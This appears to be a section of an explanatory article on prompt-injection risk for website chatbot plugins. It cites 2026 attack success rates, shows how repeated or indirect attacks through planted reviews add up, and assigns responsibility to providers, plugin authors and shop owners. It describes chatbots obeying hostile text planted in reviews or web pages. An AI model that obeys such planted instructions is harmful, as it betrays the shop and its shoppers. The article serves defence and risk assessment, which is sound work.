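Some prompt injections succeeded in two tests from 2026. In OpenAI's IH-Challenge research, people who could adapt their attacks still got past the specially trained GPT-5-Mini about one time in eight. When Khodayari and colleagues gave 13 models instructions that people had planted on real web pages, the models obeyed 3.9% of the time when the input was plain text.

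Differences between the attackers probably explain much of the gap. The web pages mostly contained familiar, blunt commands, while OpenAI's testers could watch an attempt fail and try something else. The bottle shop could face attacks similar to both, since a prankster might paste a well-known phrase into a review and a determined visitor might keep trying new approaches.

Neither test used a shop's chatbot, which would have its own rules, an index of reviews and perhaps a tool that sends messages. The best models of late 2026 are well ahead of GPT-5-Mini and may do better, but small shops often pay for small, cheap models. The OpenAI test also didn't measure what happens when a plugin puts a review in a system message.

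Shops also get less protection than the provider's own users. For ChatGPT, OpenAI supplements training with automated monitors that it can update quickly, isolates code that the model runs, and asks the user to confirm before a purchase. A shop that calls the same model through the API gets the training, but someone other than OpenAI has to isolate the tools and build the confirmation step.

### Why a low rate isn't a guarantee

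Suppose each attempt succeeds with probability p and the attempts are independent. The chance that at least one of n attempts succeeds is then

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

| Success rate per attempt | 10 attempts | 100 attempts | 1,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11.8% (OpenAI's test) | 72% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |
| 1% | 10% | 63% | over 99.9% |
| 0.1% | 1% | 10% | 63% |

Real attempts aren't independent. In the bottle shop experiment, repeating the same message usually gave the same result, so an attacker gains little by sending it a hundred times. But an attacker who tries new wordings and learns from each refusal may do better than the formula predicts.

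With indirect injection, the attacker doesn't have to repeat the attack, because a planted review can take effect each time the chatbot retrieves it for a shopper. If it works 1% of the time and the chatbot retrieves it for 1,000 shoppers, about ten of them will get the attacker's answer.

A model provider can't easily stop a visitor who keeps trying to misuse a shop's chatbot, because all the shop's visitors reach the provider through the same account. ChatKit's hosted version required the shop's server to send a separate identifier for each person, which at least lets the provider tell them apart. Without such identifiers, the plugin has to limit how many messages each visitor can send.

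Whether an attack success rate is acceptable depends on how much harm a single successful attack can do. A shop can tolerate a chatbot that writes a poem for one visitor in a hundred, but if the same chatbot can reset passwords, one successful attack in a thousand is far too many.

Providers could still promise to measure this properly. They would report the attack's success rate after one, ten and a hundred attempts, along with the model version and the role that carried the hostile text. Plugin authors could then choose a model based on evidence, which matters because the models in the Slack tool test ranged from never obeying a visitor to always obeying.

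### Whose job is it?

Leon argues that providers should build safety into their platforms. Some of the exposed map keys were Google's own, and Leon thinks it is unrealistic to expect every developer to avoid a problem that Google's engineers couldn't. Kaya and colleagues also doubt that many site owners have the expertise, but they want the plugins secured because the plugins undid the providers' safeguards.

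The providers' documents mostly make the customer responsible for security. OpenAI calls security "a shared responsibility" and tells customers to check the reviews and privacy policy of any product that asks for their API key. Its *Safety best practices* recommends that developers test their applications against hostile input. Anthropic warns that giving a tool the key gives the tool's developer access to the customer's account, and it leaves the customer to judge the developer's reputation. It also tells developers to limit the data Claude can access and the actions it can take.

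Similarly, OpenAI's bug bounty pays for new prompt injections only when the finder shows a realistic way to expose users' data. A shop's chatbot that recommends a rival's products or writes programs for free doesn't expose anyone's data, so a report about it would probably not earn a bounty.

This view obviously serves providers' interests, but there is a good argument for it. OpenAI can't know that order 1042 belongs to someone other than the visitor asking about it, or that a Slack channel reaches the whole company. Someone who knows the shop has to set those limits. If the provider tried to guess them, it would block some legitimate requests and still miss some attacks.

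The weakness is that providers write as if one developer builds the whole application and understands its data. On a website with a chatbot plugin, the person who writes the code doesn't know what each shop will connect to it, and the shop owner who does know can't change the code. Checking a product's reputation doesn't solve this problem. In 2024, an owner who picked the most popular hosted service in the study, or either of the two most popular WordPress plugins, would have got a chatbot with an unchecked conversation history.

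### Who could have prevented each failure

Different parties could have prevented the recorded failures. Only Google could have stopped old map keys from giving access to Gemini, but no model provider could have prevented AI Engine from publishing its secret token or Drift's access tokens from being stored in one place.

Falsified conversation histories are a harder case. The mistake was in the plugins, but providers could have made it rarer by storing conversations on their own servers, through a service that plugin authors could adopt easily and rely on for years. OpenAI offered server-side storage through Threads, but later shut it down.

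Providers can't always fix a flaw on every site as quickly as a chat vendor can for its own customers. A provider can train a better model, but sites that still request an old one don't benefit until the provider retires it, and then some of their chatbots stop working.

| Failure | Mainly responsible | Who can repair or limit it on many sites at once |
|---|---|---|
| Plugin exposes the API key | plugin author | provider, by disabling keys it detects and capping the bill |
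| Old public key gains access to a model | provider | provider |
| Any plugin on a site can use the shared API key | CMS | CMS |
| Visitor falsifies the conversation | plugin author or vendor | vendor, for its own customers |
| Strangers' text gets the system role | plugin author or vendor | vendor, for its own customers |
| Model obeys hostile text despite correct labels | provider | provider, on sites that use the newer model |
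| Tool or MCP connection lacks a permission check | plugin author | CMS, in part, through shared access rules |
| Chat window runs an answer as code | plugin author or vendor | vendor, for its own customers |
| Intruder takes data from a chat vendor | vendor | vendor, by revoking tokens |
| System prompt contains a secret | site owner | nobody |
| Site keeps running an old version with a known flaw | site owner | CMS, where automatic updates are on |

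Plugin authors and vendors have the most to do, but providers' defaults affect nearly every owner, including those who never open the settings page. OpenAI could set a low hard spending limit on each new project and let customers raise it. Some customers would hit the limit during a busy week, and OpenAI warns that hard limits can block legitimate requests. Even so, a small shop would lose less from an afternoon without its chatbot than from a bill run up by a thief.

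The owner's tasks are few and require no programming. They include creating a separate key for the chatbot with a hard limit, leaving automatic updates on, keeping secrets out of the system prompt and connecting the chatbot only to systems it needs. When the shop stops using the chatbot, the owner should also revoke its key at the provider and disconnect any linked accounts, because deleting the plugin may not do either.
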